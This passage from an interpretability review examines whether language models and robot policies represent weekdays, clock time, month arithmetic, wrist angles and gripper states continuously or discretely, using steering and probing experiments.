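Weekday names in the output could cause the pattern, because steering around the ring strongly changes their scores even when their probabilities are tiny. To test this, Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) before computing the probabilities. The response became much smaller but still had seven peaks. The tokens whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not weekday names, and their output vectors were no more similar to the weekday vectors than those of random tokens. Weekday outputs therefore amplify the pattern but don't fully explain it.

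Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that low sensitivity is only a proxy for where real activations lie, and nobody yet knows what causes activation plateaus. The proxy is especially doubtful for continuous quantities, because a model that uses a quantity precisely has to respond to small changes in it, so its real activations would lie in sensitive places. Brandon and colleagues' small networks were also most sensitive near the borders between 0 and 1, even though real inputs occurred there. The seven minima are good evidence that later layers treat the days as categories, but they don't prove that no real activations lie between the days.

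The choice of layer 2 also matters because, that early in the network, the vector at the weekday token probably depends mostly on the token itself, and the vocabulary has only seven weekdays. The spline could also miss the true path. If the path through real intermediate vectors curved into other dimensions, points halfway along the spline would be unusual for the model even though the representation was continuous.

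### Looking for inputs between the days

Time of day is the obvious candidate for a value between Monday and Tuesday. The best evidence that the ring represents continuous time was the shifts that Engels and colleagues saw with "very early" and "very late". However, they saw these shifts in plots, and did not test them with an intervention or compare them with the effects of phrases unrelated to time.

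Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts with sentences that combined a clock time with a day, but found them small. If each day's average stood for noon, midnight would lie halfway to the next day, about 26 degrees around the ring. The largest shift they measured for any clock time was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" produced shifts of about the same size. The model did represent the hour clearly, but 99.8% of the variation between the average vectors for different hours lay outside the plane of the ring.

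They then tested whether the model uses the small shift. The prompts ended just before a time, as in "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", and they calculated the average hour from the model's predictions. Moving the weekday's activation vector up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance along the difference between "late" and "early" phrases, with the component along the ring removed, made the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. This is strong evidence that the model does not get the hour from the angle on the ring. The two groups' measurements agree, but they disagree about whether the shift they both found represents time.

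Uncertainty between two values might also be represented in the space between them. Gupta and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the balance between the two days and reading the layer-28 vector at the full stop. For days two or three apart, the vectors formed two groups, each along the spoke of one of the named days. At an even balance, they moved 21–27% closer to the centre but stayed near the same two spokes, so only an average over both groups would have fallen in the gap.

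These results also count against a simple linear mixture, like the belief states in Shai and colleagues' small transformers. An equal mixture of Monday and Wednesday would lie on the straight line between them, at 62% of the ring's radius and in the direction of Tuesday. However, the dispute is about the gaps between neighbouring days, and there the two groups overlapped too much to separate.

To test ordinary text, they collected 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens from the web, each ending in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the plane of the ring and analysed the rest in layer 28. The root-mean-square scatter of vectors for the same day was 0.65 of the ring's radius, so many vectors landed between the averages for different days, as they would if the ring were continuous.

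The researchers then replaced the final weekday in every excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions from each. The scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius, leaving seven distinct clusters. Most of the original scatter therefore came from contexts that shifted all seven days together. Subtracting the average would not have hidden rotations of the days around the ring, so their absence is good evidence that ordinary text rarely selects intermediate values. However, few 16-token excerpts are likely to mention a time of day, and the later layers receive the vectors without the average subtracted.

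### How the steering results fit together

The two steering experiments differ in almost every choice that could affect smoothness:

| | Wurgaft and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues (main experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Arithmetic questions | Statements about a third person |
| Place of the change | Last token, layer 28 | Weekday token, layer 2 |
| What they measured | Probabilities of the days | Layer-28 vector and output probabilities at the end of the sentence |
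| Response | Smooth and in order | Steps, flat near each day |

Gupta and colleagues also repeated their test on the arithmetic questions. Steering the weekday token at layer 2 again produced steps, while steering the last token at layer 28 produced a smooth response, so the text is not the main reason for the difference. The most likely reason is that 26 layers can sharpen small differences into steps, as they do around activation plateaus, while the last few layers can do little sharpening. A smooth response near the output would then be compatible with discrete treatment in earlier layers.

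Token position could still contribute, because the two experiments steered different tokens. Steering the last token had no effect before layer 18, and steering the weekday token had stopped working by layer 22, so neither layer 2 nor layer 28 allows a fair comparison of the two positions.

A better experiment would use a question whose answer at the midpoint differs from the answers for both neighbouring days. For example, researchers could move "Tuesday" halfway to "Wednesday" and ask how many hours remain until noon on Thursday. If each day's average stands for noon, the answers for the two days are 48 and 24. A continuous representation of time would favour 36 at the midpoint, whereas separate states would give 48, 24 or a mixture of the two. Researchers would first have to check that the model answers 36 when the text specifies midnight between Tuesday and Wednesday. They could then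 repeat the intervention at every layer where the weekday token still affects the answer.

### A circle that the model does not rotate

The model may not need the space between the days if it only uses the ring to recognise which day it is. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B adds days and months differently from small networks trained on modular addition, which add numbers by rotating around circles. To find the month six months after August, Llama adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

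They located this calculation by learning a small subspace for each quantity and copying its contents from one prompt to another. Copying the starting month worked almost perfectly just before the feedforward part of layer 18. Just after it, copying the month mostly failed and copying the answer worked. But a probe could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, so the model had combined its inputs before that circle appeared.

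Other interventions revealed the intermediate sum. When the researchers copied the result for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14 (or sometimes 114). The model also distinguished sums of 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. Across all the months prompts, more than 60% of these interventions produced the predicted sum, with or without an extra 100, and none produced a month.

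The model does use circles for the sum, but their periods suit decimal numbers and not the calendar. A sum $n$ has the angle

$$\theta_T = \frac{2\pi n}{T}, \qquad T \in \{2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100\}.$$

On circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, the sum 14 is at 0, 288 and 144 degrees, and the sum 2 is at 0, 144 and 72 degrees. A circle of twelve months would put both sums at the same point, but the circles with periods 5 and 10 separate them. At period 2, neighbouring whole numbers are on opposite sides, so the midpoint between 14 and 15 is neither even nor odd. Disabling two neurons that encode whether a number is even or odd shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

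Feucht and colleagues traced most of the calculation in layer 18 to 28 neurons. Disabling these neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while accuracy was 86% when they were the only neurons kept active in that layer's feedforward part. The evidence from steering the decimal circles is a little weaker, because the researchers had to use ten times the normal radius. They also studied only one model and only forward steps in time, and they did not work out how the model turns 14 into February.

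The finding is compatible with Engels and colleagues' interventions on the starting day. Later layers can read the prompt's day or month from the circle and convert it to a number. In this sense the model uses the circle as a label and doesn't add by rotating around it, so the values between the days don't need to be meaningful.

### Values that can be swept

Continuity is easier to test when a quantity can take intermediate values. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict the next image in a simulation called mountain car, in which a car moves back and forth in a valley. Every position of the car produces a real image, so researchers can observe the network's activations for positions between any two others. The activations formed a curve in 64 dimensions, and steering along it made the car in the predicted images move smoothly up the hill.

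Along a straight line between the same two positions, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination. In Goodfire's essay on the same example, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, some straight paths crossed "voids" where the images were garbled. Others happened to cross a distant part of the curve, and the car appeared at the corresponding place.

Distances along the activation curve and the output curve again had a correlation of 0.99, but the researchers computed the output distribution from distances between activations, so the method itself produced some of the agreement. The images are better evidence, since at an intermediate point they show one car at an intermediate place rather than two faint cars at the ends. The weekday experiments could not produce similar evidence because the model can only divide its probability between named days.

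*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares several quantities within one network. It studies robot policies, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements, and concentrates on one called MolmoBot. For a quantity $z$, it defines the geometry as the path of

$$\varphi(v; c) = \mathbb{E}\big[a \mid z = v,\ \text{everything else} = c\big],$$

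the average activation vector $a$ as the value $v$ changes and the rest of the scene $c$ stays fixed. A simulator lets researchers measure this directly for some quantities by moving one thing at a time.

As the researchers turned the wrist through its full range of 345.6 degrees, the activations in the part of the network that plans movements traced an open arc. The ends of the arc were far apart, even though the wrist positions at those ends were only about 14 degrees apart. This part of the network receives the joint angle as a plain number, so some of the continuity comes directly from its input.

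The researchers also wrote false angles into the activations. After a single change of 20 or 40 degrees in either direction, the robot turned its wrist about a third as far in the opposite direction, as though correcting an error. The wrist angle therefore meets both conditions reasonably well, because real inputs fill the arc and the response depends on the size of the change. But four written angles are too few to rule out a response that changes in small steps.

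The activations encoded distance to the target object along two directions, one for distances of 15 to 70 centimetres and another for distances below 15, so they traced an L as the gripper approached. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.04. The researchers had trained each probe to level off outside its range, and this alone might have produced two directions. But when they applied the same method to artificial data with a single direction for distance, the probes were nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.95. The two-part pattern also appeared in recordings from real robots, in MolmoBot and two other policies.

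The network's activations formed two clouds, one for an open gripper and one for a closed gripper. The researchers searched for changes to the activations that would reverse the gripper's command without moving the arm, and the changes they found pointed from one cloud to the other. This looks like a pair of discrete states in a network that also represents angles and distances continuously. But the activations came from the robot's normal behaviour, and the clouds may be separate only because the robot seldom holds its gripper half open. Sweeping the gripper through partly open positions would show whether activations fill the space between the clouds.
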